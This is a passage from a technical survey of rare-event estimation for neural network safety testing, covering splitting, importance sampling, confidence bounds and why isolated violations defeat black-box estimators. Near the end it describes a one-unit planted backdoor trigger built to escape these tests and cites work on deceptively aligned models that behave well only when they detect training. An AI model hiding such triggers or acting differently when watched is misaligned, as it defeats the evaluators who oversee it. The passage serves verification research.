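Φ(g) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the noise is uniform between −ε and ε. (The 2021 paper by Tit and colleagues prints Φ⁻¹ instead of Φ, but their 2023 paper has the correct formula.) The algorithm moves the Gaussian numbers, converts them to pixels and runs the network. The violation probability stays the same, and no candidate can leave the box.

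A similar transformation turns n + 2 standard Gaussian numbers into uniform noise inside an n-dimensional ball of radius ε. It divides the numbers by the length of the vector they form, keeps the first n and multiplies them by ε.

### The Langevin move

None of the moves so far uses the direction in which the score rises. Back-propagation, which computes gradients during training, can find this direction by computing the derivative of the score with respect to every input coordinate in one backward pass. Estimating the same gradient by changing one pixel at a time would take 785 runs of the network for a 784-pixel image.

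The Langevin move adds a drift along the gradient of the log density:

x' = x + (h²/2) ∇ln γ(x) + hξ,

where γ is the target density up to a constant factor. The drift makes proposals from x to x' more or less likely than the reverse, so the full Metropolis–Hastings formula has to correct for it.

If the target is π0 restricted to s(x) ≥ L, this move's drift contains no information about the score, because γ equals π0 above the level. The gradient does not exist at the boundary. To use the score's gradient, we have to replace the hard threshold with a smooth preference for higher scores.

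### A gradient-informed estimator

Tit and colleagues did this in their 2023 estimator. They define V(x) as −s(x) for inputs that obey the property and 0 for violations, and use the intermediate distributions

π_β(x) = π0(x) e^(−βV(x)) / Z_β,

where Z_β is the average of e^(−βV) under π0. At β = 0 this is π0 itself, with Z_0 = 1. As β grows, inputs with low scores lose weight. In the limit only violations remain, and Z_β tends to p. The ratio between two successive values of Z is an average over the current particles, so p is again a product of quantities that are easy to estimate. The algorithm works as follows:

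1. Draw N particles from π0 and set β to 0 and the running estimate to 1.
2. Choose the next β so that the weights e^(−(β_new − β_old)V) have an effective sample size of αN, where α is typically between 0.8 and 0.95.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the average weight.
4. Keep each particle with a probability proportional to its weight, and replace the others with copies of the survivors.
5. Apply T gradient-based moves to each particle, with π_β as the target.
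6. Repeat from step 2 until a chosen fraction of the particles violate the property. Then multiply the running estimate by that fraction and report it.

For a standard Gaussian π0, the Langevin move below the violation threshold becomes

x' = x − (h²/2)x + (h²β/2)∇s(x) + hξ.

The second term pulls the particle back towards the origin, and the third pushes it towards higher scores. In the one-dimensional example, these terms cancel just below the threshold of 6 when β = 6, so about half the proposals go up. With α = 0.85, β rises by about 0.4 per step in this example and reaches 6 after about 15 steps, when about one particle in nine is a violation.

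Here the relative sizes of the scores matter as well as their ranking. Multiplying every score by ten makes no difference, because the algorithm chooses values of β that are ten times smaller. Cubing the scores keeps their ranking but changes the intermediate distributions.

Tit and colleagues also tried Hamiltonian moves, which give each particle a random momentum, follow the gradient for several small steps, and then accept or reject the result. A Hamiltonian move with a single step is the Langevin move. They tuned the step size using the average squared distance the particles travelled, rather than aiming for a particular acceptance rate.

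### Accuracy per network call

Tit and colleagues compared the gradient-based versions with Webb and colleagues' splitting algorithm and with a version that used the Gaussian-preserving move without gradients. They counted each gradient as two network calls. On a linear score with a known probability of 10^-6, gradients improved accuracy when there were few calls, but the advantage disappeared with more calls. At 10^-12, the gradient-based versions were clearly more accurate at every number of calls tested.

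The next test used a small MNIST network and one image, with a reference probability of 2.7 × 10^-16. Splitting's estimates were far too low with few moves per level, and it needed at least 500 to match the reference on average. The gradient-based versions came close with five to ten moves. But the splitting runs with 200 or more moves used only 8 or 16 particles. With ρ = 0.1, that leaves about one survivor per round, so a wide spread in their estimates is expected.

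The last test used two larger networks trained on ImageNet, with one image for each. On MobileNetV2, the reference probability was 3.2 × 10^-11, and both splitting and the version without gradients underestimated it. On ResNet18, the reference probability was 1.1 × 10^-8, and splitting returned zero even with many particles and moves. The version without gradients came much closer, although its estimates varied more than those of the gradient-based versions. Much of splitting's failure on ResNet18 therefore probably came from its walk inside the box or its hard levels rather than from the lack of gradients.

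The reference values came from long runs of the gradient-based method itself. On MNIST, splitting eventually reached the same value, which is a useful check. ResNet18 had no comparable check from a different kind of method, and plain Monte Carlo would have needed about 10^10 runs for a relative error of 10%.

The Langevin version was slightly more efficient on MNIST than the Hamiltonian version, even though Langevin is a special case of the Hamiltonian method. Tit and colleagues suspect that their tuning of the number of Hamiltonian steps was far from optimal.

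### When gradients help little

A saturated score has almost no gradient. With two classes and a logit margin of −20, the gradient of the probability margin is about 4 × 10^-9 times that of the logit margin, and rounding may reduce it to zero. The change of coordinates for uniform noise causes a milder form of this problem because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by 2εφ(g), where φ is the Gaussian density. This factor is 90 times smaller at g = 3 than at g = 0, so pixels near the edge of the box contribute little to the drift.

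If the score is piecewise constant, its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the drift in the Langevin move depends only on π0. Tit and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out the gradient-based method for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Black-box splitting can still run on these models if their scores have enough distinct values.

A rugged score has large gradients that point in unhelpful directions. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a score changes it by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. In *Sampling from Rough Energy Landscapes*, Plecháč and Simpson (2019) studied smooth landscapes with small, rapid oscillations of this kind added. They found that the Langevin move performed far worse as the roughness increased, and proved that an ordinary random walk is insensitive to it.

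Researchers are still developing moves that need no gradients. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) adapts an estimator that previously relied on Hamiltonian moves. *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling* (2026) compares a Langevin method with and without gradients. In one test, both versions captured the shape of the target region, but the version with gradients concentrated its particles more sharply near the boundary, especially when there were few particles. The event in that test had a probability of about 0.07, so the result is weak evidence about violations as rare as one in a billion.

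## Confidence statements and what they assume

The bounds for plain sampling hold for any network. Splitting and importance sampling need far fewer runs of the network, but their confidence intervals require extra assumptions. Splitting requires the moves to produce independent particles, and importance sampling requires q to draw from every region that holds a substantial share of p.

### The last-particle algorithm

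The most precise results concern a version of splitting that replaces one particle at a time. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*, analysed it for rare events in general, and Tit and colleagues turned it into their test for neural networks. It works as follows:

1. Draw N particles from π0 and compute their scores.
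2. Find the lowest score. If it is zero or more, stop.
3. Otherwise, record this score as the next level and discard the particle that has it.
4. Copy one of the other N − 1 particles, chosen at random, and apply t moves to the copy, keeping its score above the level.
5. Return to step 2.

Each replacement removes one particle in N, so it lowers the running estimate by a factor of 1 − 1/N. If the run records k levels below zero, the final estimate is

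p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^k.

With N = 100, reaching 10^-9 takes about 2,070 replacements.

### Why the number of levels follows a Poisson distribution

For any level L, let Λ(L) = −ln P(s(X) > L). As L rises to the violation threshold, Λ(L) rises from 0 to ln(1/p). Guyader and colleagues prove that, under ideal sampling and with a continuous score, the values Λ(L_1), Λ(L_2), … behave like the arrival times of a Poisson process with rate N, so the gaps between them are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1/N.

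The proof starts from the earlier fact that scores measured by Λ are exponential with mean 1. The smallest of N such independent values is exponential with mean 1/N, which gives the first gap. Exponential variables are also memoryless, so if one exceeds some level, the excess is again exponential with mean 1. After a replacement, the excesses of all N particles over the new level are therefore independent exponentials with mean 1, and the next gap has the same distribution as the first.

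The run records one level for each arrival before ln(1/p), so k has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). It follows that the mean of p̂ is exactly p, and that

relative error = √(p^(−1/N) − 1),

which is close to √(ln(1/p)/N) when N is large. At p = 10^-9, this gives 48% for N = 100. A relative error of 10% takes about 2,080 particles and 43,000 replacements.

The earlier example of splitting in batches needed 9 × 10^7 network runs for an idealised error of 9%, with 1,000 moves per particle at each level. With 1,000 moves per replacement, the last-particle algorithm reaches the same error in about 5.3 × 10^7 runs, but almost all of them have to happen one after another. The batch version takes only 9,000 sequential steps, each on 10^4 inputs. Tit and colleagues acknowledge that the last-particle algorithm does not suit graphics processors, and they compensate by testing several images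 at once.

### An interval on the log scale

For large N, ln p̂ is approximately normal with mean ln p and variance ln(1/p)/N. The 95% interval for p is then approximately

p̂ × exp(±1.96 √(ln(1/p̂)/N)).

For an estimate of 10^-9 with N = 100, the interval extends by a factor of about 2.4 each way, from 4.1 × 10^-10 to 2.4 × 10^-9. At 10^-18 the factor is only 3.5. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, would be a poor choice here because the relative error at 10^-18 is 72%, which would make the lower end negative.

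Guyader and colleagues checked the theory on a detector for digital watermarks, hidden marks that let a disc player recognise protected content. They represented an unmarked file by a vector of 20 Gaussian numbers. The detector raises a false alarm if this vector points almost along a secret direction or almost opposite to it. The probability of this, calculated from an exact formula, is 4.7 × 10^-11. With only 20 moves per replacement, the spread of the estimates over 100 runs matched the theory for values of N from 10 to 5,000.

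Guyader and colleagues attribute this close match to the regularity of the problem and expect worse results elsewhere. The false alarms also form two opposite cones that are mirror images, so the estimate would be correct even if every particle ended up in the same cone. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether particles can move between separate regions.

### Replacing several particles at once

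Bréhier and colleagues prove that, under ideal sampling, the estimate stays unbiased however many particles the algorithm replaces in each round. When N is large, replacing one particle per round gives lower variance and takes less computation than replacing any other small, fixed number. In their version, the level is the highest score among the discarded particles.

The algorithm of Webb and colleagues instead sets the level at the lowest surviving score, which makes the estimate slightly too high on average. Each level before the last multiplies the mean by about ρN/(ρN − 1). With ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 particles, the increase is 0.1% per level, which hardly matters. With the 300 particles they used for their largest network, it is 3.4% per level, so an estimate of 10^-9 would be about a third too high on average. This bias is smaller than the 52% random error of a single run, but averaging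 many runs would not remove it.

### A test against a critical probability

To decide whether p lies below a critical probability p_c, Tit and colleagues limit the number of levels. The network passes if the run has recorded m levels and all of them are below zero. It fails if every particle becomes a violation before then. Under ideal sampling, the chance of passing is

P(K ≥ m), where K is Poisson with mean N ln(1/p).

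This chance grows as p falls, so among networks with p ≥ p_c, one with p = p_c is the most likely to pass. The user therefore chooses the smallest m for which such a network passes with probability at most α.

For N = 2 and p_c = 10^-10, the Poisson mean is 46.05, and α = 0.01 requires m = 64. (The paper's integrals have t^m where the Gamma distribution of the m-th arrival time has t^(m−1), but its table of m values agrees with the correct formula.) At about 50 moves per step, the test takes about 3,200 network runs. The zero-hit rule would need 4.6 × 10^10 plain samples without a violation. The number of steps grows in proportion to ln(1/p_c), so lowering p_c to 10^-30 raises m only to 167.

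A run with two particles is a blunt instrument, however. The Poisson formula gives these chances of passing when p_c = 10^-10 and α = 0.01:

| True p | N = 2, m = 64 | N = 20, m = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 0.07% | below 0.001% |
| 10^-10 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 10^-12 | 13% | 96% |
| 10^-15 | 75% | above 99.9% |
| 10^-20 | 99.9% | above 99.9% |

With N = 2 particles, a network a hundred times safer than required fails the test seven times out of eight. Using 20 particles mostly solves this problem but takes eight times as many network runs.

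Two particles are also far too few to estimate p. When p is 10^-9, the standard deviation of the estimate would be 178 times p. Tit and colleagues say their method needs four orders of magnitude less computation than that of Webb and colleagues, who typically used about 1,000 particles and 1,000 moves. Much of that reduction comes from solving an easier problem than estimating p.

### The test on real networks

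A failed test produces actual violating inputs, which prove that the property does not always hold but not that p exceeds p_c. A pass proves nothing by itself, and its stated confidence assumes ideal sampling.

This difference matters for the comparison with the ERAN verifier on 225 collision-avoidance cases. Tit and colleagues used N = 2, 40 moves per step and p_c = 10^-50. Besides the 107 certified cases and the nine disputed ones, there were 103 cases that ERAN did not certify and that also failed the test. On the remaining six, ERAN either stopped with an error or exceeded its 600-second limit. Four of these failed the test, which settles them, but the two that passed remain unresolved. The test was faster than ERAN on four of the five properties.

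Tit and colleagues attribute the nine disputed passes to a p_c that was still too high, but this is hard to reconcile with the geometry. The networks have five inputs, so a violating box that fills 10^-50 of the region would be only 10^-10 as wide as the region in each direction, which is finer than single-precision numbers can usually resolve. If the nine cases contain real violations, either these form an extremely thin set or the particles failed to reach them. All ten repetitions gave the same decisions, but either explanation would produce that result.

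With many inputs, the same kind of threshold is much less strict. On MNIST, the test used p_c = 10^-35. A violating box can be 90% as wide as the region in each of the 784 pixels and still fill only about 10^-35 of it. Tit and colleagues compared the test with DeepPoly, a fast verifier that never certifies a faulty network but may fail to certify a sound one. They used four networks and the following noise sizes:

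| Noise size ε | Certified by DeepPoly | Passed by the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The share of cases without any violation lies between the two columns, as with Wong and Kolter's certificates, but at ε = 0.1 the columns are 63 percentage points apart. The test took about one second on average, compared with six to nine seconds for DeepPoly.

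The largest experiment used two ImageNet classifiers, MobileNet and ResNet50, with 100 images each and p_c = 10^-15. As ε rose from 0.02 to 0.06, the share of images that passed fell from 71% to 50% for MobileNet and from 81% to 59% for ResNet50. A test took between 1,000 and 1,600 network runs on average, and fewer at large ε because tests that find violations stop early.

No verifier could check the ImageNet results, and the test used only 20 moves per step. In the earlier Gaussian example, when moves were small enough to be accepted three times out of four, it took 139 accepted moves to halve the correlation with the starting point. If the copies barely move, each new level is only slightly above the last, so the run needs more steps to reach zero and a faulty network is more likely to pass. This is a particular concern with N = 2, because every new particle is a copy of the only survivor.

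### What finitely many moves change

Tit and colleagues prove that the distribution of Λ(L_m) approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as the number of moves grows. The proof runs the real algorithm alongside an ideal one and shows that their particles eventually coincide. It assumes that each proposal has at least some fixed probability c of being a fresh draw from π0, wherever the particle is. After t moves at level L, the two new particles then coincide with probability at least

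1 − (1 − c P(s(X) > L))^t.

This guarantee is far too weak to justify 50 moves. Near the violation threshold of a network with p = 10^-10, P(s(X) > L) is close to 10^-10. Even if c were 1, a single replacement would need t = 4.6 × 10^10 for a 99% chance of coincidence, which is as many runs as the whole zero-hit test. In practice the particles may become independent much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee this for any particular network.

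In Cérou and Guyader's variance formula, the squared relative error for large N is the ideal value plus extra terms, never negative, that come from imperfect moves. These terms measure how much a particle's chance of leading to violations still depends on its starting point for the next moves. They vanish only if the moves make successive positions independent, so the ideal value is a minimum, which Cérou and Guyader call the "incompressible" part of the variance. The log-scale interval omits the extra terms, so it is too narrow for a real run.

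A more realistic error bar comes from repeating the whole algorithm with fresh random numbers and measuring the spread of the estimates. The spread includes the extra variance but not any error that all the runs share.

Bréhier and colleagues note that, with adaptive levels, taking finitely many Metropolis–Hastings steps also introduces a bias, which disappears only as the number of steps grows without limit. The analyst can avoid this bias by choosing the levels in one run and keeping them fixed in a fresh run. With fixed levels, the estimate is unbiased for any number of moves, because each move preserves π0 restricted to inputs above the level.

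Adaptive splitting can also avoid the bias when each particle is a complete run of a simulator, as in the driving example. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* proves that the estimate is then unbiased for any score and any number of particles, provided the algorithm handles ties correctly. Different scores must therefore give the same answer on average, so the analyst can compare their estimates as a check. In the paper's experiments, however, the confidence intervals for some scores do not overlap until the number of runs is large. This "apparent bias" occurs because rare runs with very high estimates account for much of the mean.

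### Intervals from weighted samples

Importance sampling usually comes with a normal-approximation interval. The analyst computes the standard deviation S of the n weighted terms, counting each draw that obeys the property as zero, and reports

p̂ ± 1.96 S/√n.

This works well if q suits the problem. In the one-dimensional example where a violation is any x ≥ 6, drawing 690 samples from a Gaussian centred on 6 gives an interval of about ±20%.

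The interval fails when the largest weights are too rare to appear in the sample, because S is then computed without them. With 1,000 draws centred at 10, the smallest violating draw in a typical run is about 6.8. The estimate is around 2 × 10^-11, and the upper end of the interval is about 4.5 × 10^-11. The true probability is more than 20 times that upper end. The interval is supposed to contain p in 95% of runs, but it does so in fewer than 20%.

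If q misses an entire region, as in Owen's two-dimensional example, more samples only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Cérou and Guyader warn that importance sampling designed around the most likely violation can do worse than plain Monte Carlo when there are several such violations.

### Upper bounds from a defensive mixture

A defensive mixture, as in the earlier example, takes a share λ of its draws from π0 and the rest from a distribution q_s aimed at violations:

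q(x) = λ π0(x) + (1 − λ) q_s(x).

No weight can then exceed 1/λ. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to obtain an upper bound that is valid for any sample size. If no weighted term can exceed W, then with probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + S √(2 ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

(The theorem as stated in the paper puts the last term under the square root, but the proof gives the form above.) The last term accounts for large weights that may be absent from the sample. The bound does not assume that q_s covers the violations.

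Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a car's cruise control and a quadrotor. For the quadrotor, they took 85% of a million draws from π0 and set β = 10^-6. The upper bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling and a reference value of 0.0137. Both systems failed with probability around 1%, so these tests provide little evidence about very rare violations.

For rare violations, the last term dominates. With W = 1/λ and β = 0.05, it is about 8.6/(λn). Getting it below 10^-9 takes at least 8.6 billion draws, more than the 3 billion that the zero-hit rule requires. When the sample contains no violations, a direct argument gives a slightly tighter bound. Each draw violates the property with probability at least λp, so n draws contain no violation with probability at most (1 − λp)^n. This gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/(λn). For λ = 0.1, that is 30/n, ten times the bound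 from plain sampling with the same number of draws.

No calculation can improve this substantially without more information about the network. If draws from q_s never land where the violations are, only the share λ of draws can include any.

The exact search for dominating points provides that knowledge, because its half-spaces limit the weight of every violating input. In the one-dimensional example, W is e^-18, or about 1.5 × 10^-8. With 10,000 draws from a Gaussian centred on 6, the inequality that Dietrich and colleagues use then typically gives a 95% upper bound only about 8% above the estimate. This confidence bound is valid at p = 10^-9, but it is available only for networks small enough for the exact search.

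### Why lower bounds are easier

A lower bound on p requires much less. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity with mean p is at least p/α with probability at most α. For any non-negative unbiased estimate, it follows that

p ≥ α p̂ with confidence 1 − α.

At 95% confidence, p is at least a twentieth of the estimate. This bound does not depend on the variance, a normal approximation or independence between particles. It holds for importance sampling with any q. If q misses some violations, the mean of the estimate is below p, which makes the bound more conservative. The bound also holds for splitting with fixed levels and any number of moves.

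Repeating the estimate makes the bound sharper. The probability that r independent estimates are all at least p/c is at most c^r, so with confidence 1 − α, p is at least α^(1/r) times the smallest of them. With five runs and 95% confidence, the bound is 55% of the smallest estimate. An analyst can use such a bound to show that a network is not safe enough.

Approving a network requires an upper bound on its violation probability, which an unbiased estimate doesn't provide. For example, splitting with fixed levels, 10,000 particles and no moves still gives an unbiased estimate, but that estimate can be positive only if one of the original 10,000 draws is a violation. If the true probability is 10^-9, at least 99,999 runs in 100,000 return zero, and the rest return about 10^-4 on average, which is 100,000 times too high.

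## Isolated violations

Splitting finds violations by moving step by step toward inputs with higher scores. Isolated violations are violating inputs that the algorithm's moves cannot reach from the high-scoring inputs it has found. They can account for nearly all of p, and a run that misses them produces normal-looking output.

### A slope and a spike

Let the input be a pair of independent standard Gaussian numbers, x1 and x2, and let the score be x1 − 6 everywhere outside region B, defined below. Region A is the set where x1 is at least 6. Its probability is about 10^-9, and moving toward higher scores leads to it because the score rises with x1. Region B is a disc of radius 0.0042 around the point (−3, 0), where the score is 1. Its probability is about 10^-7, a hundred times that of region A, so p is about 1.01 × 10^-7.

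Just outside the disc the score is −9, which is among the lowest 0.2% of scores under π0. A ReLU network's score is continuous, so it would have to climb from −9 to 1 across a rim, but large weights can make that rim very thin.

In a splitting run with N = 1,000 particles, ρ = 0.1 and the Gaussian-preserving move with h = 0.1, the chance that at least one of the initial draws lands in B is about 1,000 × 10^-7, or one in 10,000. In the remaining runs, the first level is near x1 = 1.28. From then on, a particle could enter B only by jumping more than 4 units in one move, or over 40 standard deviations. The particles move towards A instead, and the estimate is about 10^-9.

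In the rare run that starts with a particle in B, that particle has the highest score. The first selection leaves about 10 copies of it. These copies can't move out of the disc, because everything nearby scores below the level. After the second selection there are about 100 copies, which make up the top tenth of the particles. The third level is therefore zero, and the run's estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-3.

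| Start of the run | Share of runs | Reported estimate | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particle in B | 99.99% | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |
| One particle in B | 0.01% | 10^-3 | 10^-7 |

The mean is exactly p, 1.01 × 10^-7, which agrees with the theorem that splitting with fixed levels is unbiased for any number of moves. But 9,999 runs in 10,000 give an estimate a hundred times too low, and the remaining run gives one ten thousand times too high.

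Repeating the run is unlikely to expose the problem, because a set of 30 runs has a 99.7% chance of containing none that started in B. In that case, the 30 estimates have a relative standard deviation of about 28%, as the formula for ideal sampling predicts, and their average has a standard error of about 5%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.9 × 10^-9 to 1.1 × 10^-9. The actual standard deviation of a single estimate is about 100 times p, but the observed spread reflects this only if the set includes a run that started in B.

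Averaging runs would eventually give the right answer, but reducing the relative error to 10% takes a million runs, which start from a billion draws in total. Plain Monte Carlo needs about as many draws for the same precision. Only the initial draws can find B, so the moves don't help.

### Importance sampling centred on the slope

Importance sampling fails in the same way if q is a Gaussian centred on (6, 0), the most probable violation in A. With 690 draws, it estimates the probability of A to within about 10%, but a draw from this q lands in B only about once in 4 × 10^22 attempts. The weight there is e^36, or about 4 × 10^15, so if one of the 690 draws landed in B, the estimated probability would be about six trillion. The estimator is unbiased only because of these draws, which will never happen in practice.

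Bai and colleagues observed a milder version of this in an experiment with a random walk of ten steps. The rare event was the walk straying too far from its starting point in either direction. The two directions are equally likely, so each accounts for half of p. With 10,000 samples and dominating points on both sides, the estimate was 1.93 × 10^-7, and the 95% interval extended 12% each way. With q centred on one side only, the estimate was 0.94 × 10^-7, which missed about half of p, yet the interval extended only 7% each way. The chance that any of these 10,000 samples reached the other side was below 1%.

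A missing region can also make the variance very large while barely affecting the estimate. Bai and colleagues reran a 1997 example in which Glasserman and Wang aimed q at only the more likely of the two tails of a sum of random terms. Glasserman and Wang had proved that the second moment grows without limit as more terms are added, but the estimates were still accurate because the omitted tail held less than 1% of p. We therefore can't judge from the theoretical variance whether an omitted region matters, or detect the omission from the observed variance.

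### Why ideal sampling would find B

Under ideal sampling, splitting would not miss B. The inputs above the fourth level have a total probability of about 10^-4. B makes up a thousandth of that, so on average one of 1,000 independent draws from this set would be in B. The expected number would be 10 at the next level and 100 at the one after. The run would end after about seven levels with an estimate near 10^-7.

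Splitting is mathematically sound, but its main assumption fails here. It assumes that a copied particle becomes a fresh draw from all inputs above the level. The inputs above each level form two separate pieces, and with short moves a copied particle becomes at best a fresh draw from the piece it started in. Almost every run starts with all its surviving particles in the same piece.

Particles can miss the second region even if it is not a spike and is connected to the first. Suppose the score is the larger of x1 − 6 and 5(x2 − 5), so that x2 ≥ 5 is also a violation. This second region has probability 2.9 × 10^-7, about 290 times that of A. But at the first level, the second condition affects the score only where x2 is above 4.06, and 97.5% of runs start with no particle there. Below 4.06, raising x2 does not change the score, so a particle can get there only by drifting. With enough moves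 one would, because the inputs above the level are all connected. Removing the factor of 5 solves the problem, since particles can then climb toward x2 ≥ 5 from the first level.

Engineers know this weakness from subset simulation, their version of splitting. Breitung (2019), in *The geometry of limit state function graphs and subset simulation*, gives counterexamples and argues that the method works only under implicit assumptions about the structure of the failure region. In the example with the steep second slope, the inputs that pass the easy thresholds are a poor guide to where most failures are. *Subset sampling method*, a documentation page for the software library OpenTURNS, warns that some shapes of the failure boundary can stop the method from converging to the true probability.

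### A limit for all black-box methods

Better moves or a better score can fix the second example, but not the first. No method that learns about the network only by running it can reliably find a small violating region in an unknown location with far fewer than 1/p runs.

To prove this, suppose an algorithm may run the network n times. It can choose each input based on all previous results, and each result may include the gradient. Take a network that has no violations, and divide its input region into K pieces that each have probability p = 1/K. Choose one piece at random, call it the needle, and change the network's behaviour only there, so that every input in the needle is a violation.

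Suppose the algorithm runs on the original network, which has no violations. Its n inputs fall in at most n of the K pieces. The needle was chosen independently of these inputs, so it is one of those pieces with probability at most n/K = np. Now suppose the algorithm runs on the changed network with the same random numbers. Until an input lands in the needle, the algorithm sees the same results as before and makes the same choices, so it finds the needle with probability at most np. If it doesn't find the needle, it gives the same final answer as for the original network.

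This bound applies to splitting, importance sampling and gradient-based attacks. For a 99% chance of finding an isolated violation, any method needs at least 0.99/p runs and plain Monte Carlo needs 4.6/p. No method can therefore be five times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo at finding such a violation.

The acceptance test with two particles uses about 3,200 network runs to test for p_c = 10^-10 at 99% confidence. A network without violations always passes. If a network has a randomly placed needle of probability 10^-10, the limit means that the test finds it at most 3.2 times in ten million. A network at the critical probability should pass at most 1% of the time, but these networks almost always pass. The stated confidence therefore holds only if ordinary draws land on slopes that lead to the violations and the moves can follow those slopes.

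One such assumption is a limit on how steeply the score can rise. In the two-region example, the score climbs from −9 to 0 within a few thousandths of a unit. If it could rise by at most 10 per unit of distance, B would have to be surrounded by a wide slope, and inputs within about 0.47 of the disc would score above the first level. One or two of the 1,000 initial particles would typically start there, and B would no longer be isolated.

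The limit also explains why the convergence guarantee for the moves is so weak. Under the proof discussed earlier, a single replacement at p = 10^-10 could require 4.6 × 10^10 moves. A better proof might lower this number, but not to a practical level for all networks. If the test with 64 steps had its stated confidence for every network, it would find needles with 99% probability. Finding them that reliably takes at least 9.9 × 10^9 runs, or about 150 million moves per step. The published experiments with this test used at most a few hundred moves per step. Fast convergence is possible only for networks whose scores have a favourable shape, and someone has to establish that shape by other means.

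### Which networks have isolated violations

Some evidence suggests that the important violations are not isolated when ordinary noise is added to a small image classifier's input. Bai and colleagues added Gaussian noise to an MNIST digit and estimated how often a network with two layers of 20 ReLU units changed its label. They centred q on the single most probable violation, and the estimates agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever both were available. Adding up to 40 more centres made no noticeable difference. But at the largest noise level, where p was about 1.2 × 10^-5, the 10^7 plain Monte Carlo draws produced about 120 violations. An isolated region with a probability of 10^-7 would have added about one more, too few to notice.

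Webb and colleagues succeeded on all 172 violable properties of their collision-detection network, which is similar evidence, but finding one violating region does not rule out a second. The number of particles made no visible difference to their estimates, but this is not reassuring. The same would usually be true in the two-region example, because even 100,000 particles have only a 1% chance of including one in B.

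Isolated violations are a more serious concern when someone creates them on purpose. A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that makes a network misbehave whenever it appears in the input. A single extra ReLU unit can be enough. Take nine pixels and rescale the noise in each to a number u between 0 and 1. Let the unit compute

max(0, u_1 + u_2 + … + u_9 − 8.585),

and connect it to the logit of a wrong class with a very large weight. Under uniform noise, the sum exceeds 8.585 with probability 0.415^9/9!, or about 10^-9. For all other inputs, the unit outputs zero, and the network has exactly the same scores and gradients as before. A particle that climbs the score has no reason to brighten those nine pixels together.

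A trigger that a network learns from examples may be easier to find. If half the pattern already raises the score a little, particles can follow that rise to the full pattern. But an attacker who can edit the weights directly can prevent partial patterns from raising the score.

Webb and colleagues include a caveat about adversaries because the violations may have a total probability below the floor P_min, or even zero. This caveat covers only part of the problem. Splitting would also miss the trigger above, even though its probability of 10^-9 is far above the floors they used.

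Wu and Hilton discuss *deceptive alignment*, a similar danger that involves no outside attacker. A deceptively aligned model uses clues to distinguish training from deployment, and behaves well only in training. They suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet in deployment, and then estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour. If the model reacts only to a complete and specific clue, nearby inputs may give the estimator no warning, as with a planted trigger.

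Some computations produce isolated violations without any hidden trigger. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate as about 2^-256 by treating the hash as random.

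The same function shows that splitting needs more than a score with many levels. Suppose a violation is any input whose hash begins with 30 zeros, which has a probability of about 10^-9. The number of leading zeros is a score with 30 evenly spaced levels, each half as likely as the one before. But changing one bit of the input produces an unrelated hash, so only about one move in a million keeps a particle at 20 leading zeros, and about one in 500 million keeps it at 29. Splitting therefore needs about as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. A person who knows how the function works can calculate the probability without running it.

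Wu and Hilton conclude from such cases that importance sampling is at least as hard as searching for a violation. Splitting is also at least as hard, because it can produce a positive estimate only after a particle reaches a violation.

### More particles and more runs

A splitting run needs 3 × 10^7 particles to have a 95% chance of including one in B. Dividing these particles among 30,000 independent runs gives the same chance. The total is the same as the number of samples that the rule of three gives for plain sampling at a probability of 10^-7.

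Independent restarts are much more useful when a fair share of runs can reach the other region. If one run in ten does so, 30 runs have a 96% chance of including at least one that does. A run that disagrees strongly with the rest is then worth investigating. In the two-region example, a few thousand plain draws would show that the outlying estimate of 10^-3 is too high, but the violating particles from that run are real, and they are the only evidence of the region that holds 99% of p. An analyst who dismissed the estimate as an error and reported the median would miss that region.

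The initial draws also provide an upper bound on p that needs no assumption about the moves. Thirty runs of 1,000 particles give 30,000 independent draws from π0. If none is a violation, p is below 10^-4 with 95% confidence. The estimate of 10^-9 is lower by a factor of 100,000, and that entire difference depends on the assumption that the moves work.

### Attacks as starting points

Adversarial attacks can find regions that the particles miss. Once an attack has found an input in B, importance sampling can estimate the region's probability if q has a component of the right width. Draws from a Gaussian centred on B with the same covariance as π0 land in the disc about once in 110,000 times. If the standard deviation instead equals the disc's radius, 39% of draws land there, and a few hundred draws are enough for a relative error of 10%.

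Adding the attack's result to the initial particles of a splitting run would be a mistake. The algorithm treats each of its 1,000 particles as a draw from π0, so it would count the added particle as a thousandth of the distribution. Every run would then give an estimate of about 10^-3.

A gradient-based attack can find a violation only if it starts where the gradient leads there. In the two-region example, the gradient points towards A everywhere outside the disc and its rim, because the trigger unit has zero gradient unless it is already active. Running the attack from many starting points makes it more likely to find an isolated region with a broad slope around it, but helps little in finding a needle, which has no such slope.

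### Long-range moves

Short moves cannot cross a gap between two regions, so another option is to mix in longer ones. Suppose one move in ten proposes a fresh draw from π0. With 1,000 particles each making 1,000 moves at each of nine levels, the run makes 900,000 such proposals. Each lands in B with probability 10^-7, so about 9% of runs would find B, compared with 0.01% before. However, 900,000 plain draws from π0 would have the same chance of finding B.

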